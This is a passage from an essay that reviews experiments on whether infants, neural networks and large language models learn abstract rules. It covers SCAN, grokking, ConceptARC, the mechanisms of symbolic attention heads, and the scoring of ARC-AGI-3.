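Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 63 experiments on a total of 1,318 infants. The average difference in looking time was 0.25 standard deviations, much smaller than the 1.13 in Marcus's first experiment. Infants did better with speech and other meaningful material, such as pictures of dogs, than with tones or abstract shapes. They also checked whether the positive results might be flukes that journals had selected for publication. If so, the significant *p*-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, but they clustered near 0, which suggests that the small effect is real.

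Two large replications have since failed to find the effect. Geambașu and colleagues used the original sound files and procedure to test 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for 6.60 seconds while the unfamiliar pattern played and 6.52 seconds while the familiar one did. They may have ignored the pattern because the syllables contained English sounds that were too new to them.

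In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) used new syllables that suited many languages. They analyzed data from 650 infants between about five and twelve months old, from 30 laboratories, and had published their plan before collecting the data. The infants again looked equally long at both patterns. Only one of the 31 samples showed a significant effect. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measurement made no detectable difference. One laboratory mistakenly played the training speech for four minutes instead of two, and its infants didn't show the effect either.

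Visser and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 30 in favor of no effect, meaning that the data are about 30 times more probable if there is no effect than if there is one. They calculated it with a flat prior, which treats enormous effects as just as likely as small ones and so tends to exaggerate the support for no effect. Their estimate of the effect is better evidence. At the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, infants looked about 3% longer at the unfamiliar pattern, compared with about 40% longer in the original experiment.

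These results remove most of the support that the 1999 experiment gave to built-in symbols. They are somewhat easier to explain if rules emerge with experience, but Visser and colleagues rightly say that their study does not settle the debate. An infant may recognize a pattern and still find both kinds of sequence equally interesting. Two follow-up projects are looking for signs of learning in pupil size and brain activity instead. The results do not much affect the comparison between AI and people in premise 2, because older children and adults plainly learn such rules. They make the ten simulations less important, since each was built to reproduce an effect that other laboratories have struggled to find.

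### Networks that could not use a new verb

Tests on networks are easier to interpret, because the experimenter controls all the training data. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created a set of 20,910 commands called SCAN. A network reads a command in simple English and must write out the actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct answer is to turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. The networks started with random weights, so they had no prior knowledge of English.

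When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. A similar network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the others right, so it was doing much more than memorizing whole commands.

The networks failed when tested on a new verb. The training data included "jump" only on its own, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The networks were then tested on commands like "jump twice". Anyone who understands "run twice" and "jump" can do this, but the best network got 1.2% right. The networks also had difficulty with commands that required longer action sequences than any in training, where the best score was 20.8%.

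The networks' internal activity suggests why "jump" was so hard. Lake and Baroni measured how similarly one network represented different commands, on a scale where 1 is identical. The closest match to "run" was "look", at 0.73. The closest match to "jump" was only 0.15, so what the network had learned about "run" did not carry over to "jump". The best network did much better with "turn left", getting 90.3% of the new commands right. "Turn left" also occurred only on its own in training, but the action it names was part of the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left".

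Even there, the errors were odd. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". A person who made that mistake would seem not to understand the words.

A single use of "jump" arguably gives a network no evidence that it is the same kind of word as "run", so Lake and Baroni added a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. The score on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks improved gradually, as though each new example extended what they could do only a little. A learner with a rule for "twice" should have needed only one or two examples.

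*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalization. It also cites an experiment on a different task in which a few of many networks, identical except for their random starting weights, learned to combine functions properly. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarizes follow-up studies in which convolutional networks did better on SCAN than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. These results resemble Marcus's copying example, in which a network could represent the rule but didn't learn it through ordinary training.

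### Training on a stream of small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the training but kept an ordinary network, a transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no special parts for symbols. They trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own small invented language.

In each episode, a program generated a random grammar. Four words each stood for a colored circle, and three others acted on the words around them. The network received 14 examples with answers and a new phrase without one, and had to write the circles for the new phrase. Back-propagation then adjusted the network's weights. The same words meant something else in the next episode, so remembering their meanings was useless. The network could reliably reduce its error only by learning a general method for working out meanings from the examples.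 Learning such a method is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. In the final test the weights were fixed, so the network had to rely on in-context learning.

The test language was not among the training languages. In one version, *dax* stands for a red circle, *wif* for a green one and *lug* for a blue one. *Blicket* puts the circle for the word after it between two copies of the circle for the word before it, so *wif blicket dax* is green, red, green. *Kiki* swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so *dax kiki lug* is blue, red. Someone who has learned these words from simple examples should be able to work out that *wif blicket dax kiki lug* is blue, green, red, green.

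Twenty-five adults studied the same 14 examples and answered ten new phrases. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the network. A random guess would be right 2.8% of the time for an answer of two circles, and less often for longer ones. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network's scores come from the most systematic of ten training runs. That network got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer.

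The network also made two kinds of mistakes that people make. It sometimes treated every word as the name of one circle, or kept the circles in the order of the words when it should have reversed them. Lake and Baroni had trained it to do this by making the target for some phrases a wrong answer of one of these kinds, about as often as people gave such answers. The errors therefore show that a network can imitate people's habits, but not that it would develop them by itself.

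The more important objection is that the training supplied the skill as well. The clearest example is the two researchers' return to SCAN, where they shuffled the meanings of the words between episodes, so that "jump" could take the meaning of "walk" in one and of "run" in another. This gave the network evidence that the verbs are interchangeable, which the original training lacked. The score on new "jump" commands rose to 99.78%, but the score on longer sequences was zero.

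| SCAN commands used for testing | Best score in 2017, ordinary training | Score in 2023, changing meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | 99.78% |
| Longer action sequences than in training | 20.8% | 0% |

Lake and Baroni accept that the method works only when a new episode resembles the ones the network has practiced on. Within that limit, they have shown that an ordinary transformer can combine new words systematically, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers doubted. Lake and Baroni also point out that children become better at learning words as they grow, and that people need years of education to master mathematics and logic. No child practices on 100,000 artificial grammars, but the objection that the skill came from practice could apply to people too.

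Forecasts of AI depend on how far practice with one type of generalization carries over to others. If every new type needed its own training episodes, developers would always be adding more. The score of zero on longer sequences suggests this could be a serious problem. But the network in the circle experiment did handle longer answers, so the failure seems to depend on the training procedure rather than on transformers themselves. Lake and Baroni proposed mixing episodes that practice generalization into the training of large language models. Their preliminary tests suggested that systematic generalization was still difficult for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, or at least that the question was open.

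### A network that found a method for addition

The networks described so far had to apply rules to words. Other experiments gave a network only inputs and results, and tested whether it found the rule connecting them. One such rule is addition on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Mathematicians call this modular addition, and the clock can have any number of hours.

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on part of the table for operations of this kind and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could not use its digits. In a well-known run on modular division, the network got almost all of its training examples right within about 1,000 steps but still failed on the unseen ones, apparently because it had memorized the training examples. By about a million steps, it also got nearly all of the unseen examples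 right. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on a clock with 113 hours, and then studied its weights. It had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a number $a$, it computed the sine and cosine of $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It then combined two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry:

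$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The network used the sine and cosine to give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is correct. With a single value of $k$, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network added the scores from several values of $k$. A wrong answer that scores high for one value scores low for another, so the correct answer has a clearly higher total.

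Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the computation. Only removing the angles that the network relied on ruined its answers. They also found that the general method formed gradually while the network still seemed to be only memorizing. The training penalized large weights, which favored the general method over a long list of memorized answers, and the memorized answers eventually faded.

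The network filled in 70% of a table by a method nobody had given it, which is good evidence against the idea that networks can only store associations. However, each of the 113 numbers had appeared in many different sums during training. A new symbol for a 114th number would have no position on the circle, so the network could not add it to anything. The network had found a general procedure for familiar items, but not a rule with variables that any new item can fill.

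### A network that predicted orbits without finding gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for a physical law in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between any two bodies:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, Newton's law also covers falling apples and the tides. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict planets' next positions very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had found something like Newton's law.

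The researchers could not answer this from accurate predictions alone, so they used what they call an inductive bias probe, which is based on the idea that a learner's assumptions become visible when it has to extrapolate from very little information. They gave the trained network a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined how it extended those examples to other cases. A network that already represented orbits in terms of forces should have extended them correctly, but this one did not. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its answers, the one they found looked nothing like Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems.

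A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data and a network about the size of GPT-2. The paper treats the learner's inductive biases as the key to which kind of model it acquires. It is easy to see why they would matter here. If $x_t$ is a planet's position at time $t$, and $\Delta t$ is a short interval, then approximately

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

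where $a_t$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that could use only the last two positions would have to work out $a_t$, and with it something like Newton's law. A network with a long record of past positions can fit an ellipse and follow it, without representing any force. Nothing in ordinary next-position training favors Newton over Kepler if both predict equally well.

Vafa and colleagues found the same thing with networks trained on sequences of moves in Othello, which tended to generalize according to which moves were legal next. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so training a network only to continue the game legally does little to make it tell them apart. The difference matters for other tasks, because networks that did better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the true state of the world.

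The network trained on modular addition learned the general rule, probably because memorized answers did not help with unseen sums and the penalty on large weights discouraged memorization. In the orbit experiment, the shortcut already worked well. The addition result does not fit the strict form of premise 2, that learning systems cannot find general rules. Both experiments fit a weaker version, that a network trained only to predict finds the underlying rule when the training rewards doing so and may otherwise learn something narrower.

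It is hard to tell how much of this applies to the far larger models of 2026, because none of these experiments measured a trend that extends to them. The largest networks tested on SCAN had 400 units per layer. One with a single layer of 50 units did best on long sequences, but that is little evidence that a model many thousands of times larger would do no better. The training also differs. The orbit network was trained only on orbits, whereas a large language model has been trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law, so asking it about gravity would not show whether it could have found the law itself.

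## Experiments on rule learning in large language models

Experimenters testing whether a language model can find a rule for itself prefer rules that nobody has written down. They invent a word or an alphabet, put the evidence in the prompt and check whether the model works out the rule through in-context learning.

### Learning what "wudsy" means

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, reused a task that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues had given to people in 2016. The learner sees a set of one to five objects, which differ in size, color and shape, and guesses which are "wudsy". It then gets the right answers before seeing the next set. After 25 sets it has seen about 75 objects.

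The task has 112 rules. Of these, 34 depend only on the object's own features, as in "blue or small". The other 78 also depend on the rest of the set, as in "the same color as another object". To state one of these 78 exactly, a learner needs a quantifier, a logical word such as "some" or "all".

The models, released between 2019 and 2024, received the objects as text, such as "medium green triangle". The table shows how many objects some of the models labeled correctly in the last quarter of the task, when they had seen most of the evidence.

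| Learner | Rules about the object alone | Rules that involve the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 91.6% | 74.0% |
| GPT-2 (2019), 14 sets only | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

On rules about single objects, the best models did at least as well as people. The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look. GPT-2 scored 70.9% there but did no better on the easy rules, which suggests that a learner can reach about 70% without understanding much. GPT-4 scored only three percentage points higher than GPT-2, and people were not far above it either.

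GPT-4's results on this task have varied between tests. Kevin Ellis had earlier found that it scored well below people, perhaps because he worded the prompt differently. When Loo and colleagues retested the same version of GPT-4 in March 2025, its score on the harder rules had dropped to 69.3%, probably because OpenAI had changed the model.

### The Bayesian rival

Until then, the best model of how people do this task was a Bayesian language of thought, a version of the program-search account of rules. Its designers supply logical building blocks, such as "and", "or", "not" and "there exists", and the model weighs the rules it can build from them by their length and fit. To judge a new object $x$, it averages over these rules:

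$$P(x \text{ is wudsy}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{data})\,\bigl[\alpha\, r(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\bigr]$$

Here $r(x)$ is 1 if rule $r$ makes the object wudsy and 0 if it doesn't. The learner follows the rule with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise says "wudsy" with probability $\beta$. Suppose "blue" has probability 0.8 and "blue or small" has probability 0.2, with $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.5. For a small green circle, the result is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23, so the model predicts that 23% of people will call it wudsy. Researchers choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit human answers.

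Loo and colleagues gave a language model the same advantage by tuning about 2% of Gemma 7B's weights on people's answers, then tested it on new lists of objects. The tuned model explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers and fit them better than the Bayesian model did. When a new object contradicted the obvious guess and people's accuracy dipped, Gemma's usually dipped too. The Bayesian model learned more of the rules, but often in a different way from people. When the researchers tuned Gemma on the correct labels instead, it got 92.7% right but explained only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers.

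To check whether Gemma had learned a separate shortcut for each rule, the researchers left 20 rules out of the tuning. The fit on those rules was about as good, but they used the same building blocks as the others. Tuning made almost no difference on rules about the majority or minority in a set, which used new building blocks. The tuned model also stayed near chance on "the same color as another object", which people did learn. This gap is serious because sameness is also the relation behind the ABA pattern.

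### What GPT-4 said its rule was

Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule before it labeled each set. On the rules about single objects, 93.4% of its labels in the last quarter were correct, and its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. Yet by the end it had found the true rule, or an equivalent one, in 44.1% of cases. The Bayesian model's most probable rule was right in 82.4% of cases.

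Many of GPT-4's rules were lists of features that had received a "yes" so far. When the correct rule was "blue or small", it settled on small triangles and rectangles, which accounts for 70% of the labels. When the correct rule was "the same color as another object", it proposed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that are not green, which accounts for 39%. It never found the correct rule when that rule needed a quantifier.

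This looks like the network the objectors describe, which accumulates associations. But Piantadosi's participants also described their rules vaguely, so nobody knows whether people would do better. People might also remember a mix of features that happens to give mostly correct answers.

### Letter strings in an unfamiliar alphabet

Researchers have long disputed whether a wrong answer to an analogy problem shows that the model lacks the rule. The problems come from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

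In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, a model from 2020, solved such problems about as well as people. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing its training data, in which the alphabet is common. They gave it problems with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters, and it did worse. The table shows an ordinary problem and two altered ones that use an invented alphabet beginning *t g m a r s e*.

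| Alphabet and step | Example | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one place | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l → ? | i j k m |
| Invented, one place | t g m a → t g m r | g m a r → ? | g m a s |
| Invented, two places | t g m a → t g m s | g m a r → ? | g m a e |

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that included about 1,900 human answers to the simplest problems alone. They used shuffled alphabets and alphabets made of symbols, and separately checked whether the models could follow an invented order. The changes reduced the models' performance much more than people's.

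Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued in a reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), that the altered problems also test counting. In a model's training data, *m* follows *l* many times, but in a new alphabet the model has to find a letter's place and count from there. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which can count reliably, its accuracy rose to roughly the human level. Without code, it did about as badly as the critics had found.

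If the reply is right, GPT-4 inferred the rule "replace the last letter with a later one" but had trouble finding the later letter. That is a real weakness in a model working without help, but not the one the critics had in mind. The reply gives less support to the original claim about GPT-3, which had no such help.

Patterns that involve no counting are a cleaner test. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) gave 25 people rows of icons with patterns such as ABCDDCBA and asked them to complete each row. Eight models with publicly available weights received the same rows as words. People got 82.7% right. The three largest models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B from 2024 and a DeepSeek model from early 2025, scored between 75% and 81.8%. The average for all eight was 40.6%, and guessing would give 25%, so the smaller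 models mostly failed at a task the largest did nearly as well as people.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

The opposite problem is a correct answer that comes from a rule nobody intended. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied this with puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) grouped such puzzles under 16 simple concepts, including "inside and outside" and "same and different". People did far better than every machine at the time, and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) also found a large gap between people and GPT-4.

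By 2025 the gap in correct answers had closed. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gave the 480 ConceptARC tests to three models released that year: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to state their rule as well as draw the new grid. The researchers then classified each rule as the intended one, an unintended one that still fits all the examples, or one that doesn't fit them.

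In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant and Claude both described it this way. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by color code, and removing the first two. This rule fit every example, even though the color codes are arbitrary, but it gave the wrong grid in the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle of a row. Claude got the right answer by choosing the second-smallest color code among the least frequent colors.

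| Solver | Correct, grids as text | Correct, grids as images | Correct text answers with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 80.3% |
| People | not tested | 73% | 74.0% (images) |

The models in this table could run Python code. The human figure in the last column is misleadingly low, because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. Of the rules they could classify, 91.1% matched the intended rule. If the same was true of the unclassified rules, people found both the right answer and the intended rule in about 67% of the tests, compared with 55% for o3. o3 gave slightly more correct answers than people did.

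With images the pattern reversed, and all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. Gemini, for example, stated the rule in 23.5% of the tests but drew the right grid in only 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put objects slightly out of place. Scoring the models on their grids alone therefore overstated their understanding on text tasks and understated it on image tasks.

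### How much the stated rules prove

A model's stated rule might have little to do with how it found the answer. The rule matched the grid the model drew in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, but that shows only that the two outputs agree. The rules also varied a lot between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 tests three times each, each model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases.

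The comparison with people is also uneven, since people saw pictures and the models mostly saw numbers. Someone solving the puzzles from grids of digits might well notice that one digit was larger than another. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They object to a different claim, that the models were reasoning with human-like concepts, which researchers had inferred from high scores on the same text version.

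Which rule counts as "intended" also depends on human judgment. A few examples always fit many rules, as with Marcus's four binary numbers, and people tend to agree on one because they share an inductive bias towards objects and their positions. For forecasts of AI, an unusual rule matters mainly if it fails on new cases, and some of these rules would be hard to catch. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the intended rule was to pick the shape at the bottom of the pile, but Claude picked the color that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. Claude's rule worked on all the examples and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail on a slightly different pile.

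Researchers can catch more of these rules by testing each one more often. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. They published 1,600 puzzles in November 2026, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B from 2026, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in 23.2%.

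If Qwen had learned each rule either perfectly or not at all, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If its errors had fallen at random, the figure would have been about 1% (0.635 to the tenth power). The real figure lies between the two, so Qwen had often learned something about a puzzle that worked on some grids and not on others. Either an incomplete rule or drawing errors would cause this. A solver that knows the rule and draws 95% of grids correctly gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. The study tested only models, so there is no human figure for comparison.

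Two other results help to interpret the 23.2%. The older Qwen3-32B scored 10.5% on the same grids, so a newer model of similar size did six times as well. The researchers also trained a network with only 18 million weights on the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58.3%, more than any of the language models. The small network could evidently represent many of the rules but needed far more than three examples to find them. This resembles the original complaint that networks need too much experience.

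Mondorf and colleagues deliberately tested only open-weight models, so their results do not apply to leading proprietary ones such as GPT-6 Astra. Mitchell's group has extended its own approach in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which treats each puzzle as a small skill and tests it in five ways. These include the usual test of producing the new grid, and writing the rule as a working program. The name alludes to Potemkin villages, since a model might do well on the usual test while having little of the underlying skill.

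### Parts of a network that act like variables

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it applies a rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used the ABA and ABB patterns from the infant experiments, but with random words or pieces of words. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished third, which the model completed correctly 95% of the time.

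They concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. At each position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, and at each position $j$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. All three are lists of numbers. Leaving out a scaling constant, its output is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

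The head therefore takes most of its output from positions whose keys match the query. Suppose the prompt is *ba-do-ba*, *ki-mu-ki*, *ze-po*. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that deal with it in turn:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads match the last item of each complete example with the earlier item it repeats. They pass on mainly where the match was, and much less about which word it was. The second *ba* and the second *ki* both get something like the label A.
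2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads look back from the end of the prompt at these labels and predict that the next item will also be an A.
3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the item that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, which is *ze*, and the model outputs it.

To test whether the labels control the answer, the researchers copied the activity of particular heads from one prompt into another. A second prompt might be *do-ba-ba*, *mu-ki-ki*, *po-ze*, which follows the ABB pattern. Its correct answer is also *ze*, and its complete examples end in the same words as before, but *ba* and *ki* now have the label B. If the heads carry words, copying their activity from the second prompt into the first should not change the answer. If they carry labels, the first prompt should now produce its own B, *po*, which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

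The researchers measured the effect by how much the copying raised the model's score for *po* relative to its score for *ze*. With $f$ for the scores before copying and $f^*$ for those afterwards, this is

$$s = \bigl[f^*(po) - f^*(ze)\bigr] - \bigl[f(po) - f(ze)\bigr]$$

If *po* was 6 points behind *ze* and is now 2 ahead, then $s$ is 8. A small number of heads had large effects, in the layers and positions that the three-stage account predicts. Switching off the most important heads in each group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to nearly zero. When the researchers started with the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all of them to reduce the probability as much.

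Llama 3 uses a label that any word can carry, and later exchanges the label for the word. This is very close to what Marcus means by a variable, and nobody built it into the model. Yang and colleagues conclude that both sides of the old debate were partly right, because the network seems to use symbols but learned to do so from ordinary training.

The heads' output still carried some trace of the particular word, so the labels are not perfectly abstract, and a rule might work better with some words than with others. Content affects people's reasoning in a similar way. The evidence also covers only two very simple rules in one model, and the copying test used 20 prompts that the model had already answered correctly. These results don't show that the same heads would help with "the same color as another object" or with a grid puzzle.

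### Why such mechanisms develop

Llama 3's training data are too large and mixed to show what produced these heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and varied the training data. They then swapped the internal label for A with the one for B and counted how often the network's answer changed to match. A network that uses such labels should change its answer nearly every time.

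With 200 different training examples, the answer almost never switched, and the network also failed on new examples. With 100,000 examples, it always switched. Switching also depended on the number of different symbols. Networks trained with 100 symbols completed new sequences correctly, but their answers switched only 5% of the time. Training on ten rules instead of two, with the same 100 symbols, raised this to 95%. Networks trained with few symbols also eventually developed the labels if training continued long after they had mastered the task, much like the late improvement in networks that learn modular addition.

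In another experiment, Li and Webb made a shortcut available by assigning some symbols only to the A role and others only to the B role during training. When every symbol had a fixed role, the networks still got nearly everything right on ordinary tests, but the label swap almost never changed their answers. When the researchers then reversed the roles, networks trained with 100 symbols failed because they had learned which symbols tend to be the answer. Networks trained with far more symbols still succeeded.

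The type of network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that might help with symbols, and the labels still appeared. They even appeared in a plain network with no attention heads, the kind that Marcus said could not learn to copy odd numbers. Unlike his, this network shared some weights across positions, because it represented each symbol by the same list of numbers wherever it occurred. The tests used symbols from the training vocabulary, so they do not show that a network can apply a rule to a new symbol.

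The small networks reproduced only the first of Llama 3's three stages. They inferred the rule with symbol abstraction heads but applied it by a different method, and Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages need a wider range of rules. If varied data have the same effect in large models, developers may be able to get more rule-like behavior by broadening the training data, without building in symbols. Models trained on narrow data would still tend to learn shortcuts, which ordinary tests could miss.

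## Tests in which AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar games

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter chose the evidence, either some labeled objects or a few finished grids, and the model only had to find a rule that fit. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar gadget has to gather evidence by pressing buttons, and may not know at first what the gadget is for. The games of ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, test this kind of learning.

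### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The test grew out of François Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". He proposed judging a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, not by how good it is at any one skill. AlphaGo's skill at Go, for example, is a poor guide to how it would handle a new game.

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, came out with the paper. Its puzzles are the colored grids that Mitchell's group later imitated. They rely only on basic ideas about objects and shapes, and each one is different, so memorized answers are useless. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, got about 20% right with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train a network on each new puzzle's examples. *ARC-AGI-3* credits OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before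 answering, with the first real progress by language models. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The best contest entry that year scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement for its next model, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reported a score of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

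ARC Prize doubts such high scores still measure what Chollet had in mind. A computer can generate and check these puzzles, so a developer can have a model write millions of them, solve them and train on the successful reasoning. If the practice puzzles are varied enough, the test puzzles are no longer really new. The foundation believes something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose, and it designed ARC-AGI-3 to make such training harder.

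### 135 games without instructions

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both, and then work out that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen.

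Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes succeed, and the later ones combine several mechanics. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The 135 games form three sets. The 25 public games are for demonstration. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the remaining 55 fully private for its annual contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should be of limited help.

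ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a testing center in San Francisco. They had no training and could attempt each game only once. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%." That is true of people as a group, since at least one tester finished each game, but as many as eight of the ten testers may have failed a given game. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

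The score depends on the number of moves. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. If the AI needs $a$ moves, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The cap prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from inflating the result. (The technical paper is inconsistent here: its text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula allows 1.15 squared, or 132%.) Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, the score is

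$$E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

where $S_l$ is the score on level $l$, or zero if the AI did not finish it. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall result is the average over all games.

Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many moves on the next two and fails the last. The weights add up to 21. The first three levels contribute 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the next two contribute a quarter of (4 + 5), or 2.25. The score is 8.25 / 21, or 39%. Without the squaring it would be 50%.

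### Scores below 1%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Finishing only the first level of a six-level game earns at most 1/21, or 4.8%, of that game's score. Opus 4.6 did about as well as a player who matched the human baseline on the first level of one game in ten and finished nothing else.

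A much simpler system had scored 12.58% in a preview contest in 2025, although on only three hidden games. It was a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen and tried as many of them as it could. This was closer to systematic search than to understanding, but the language models were not even searching systematically.

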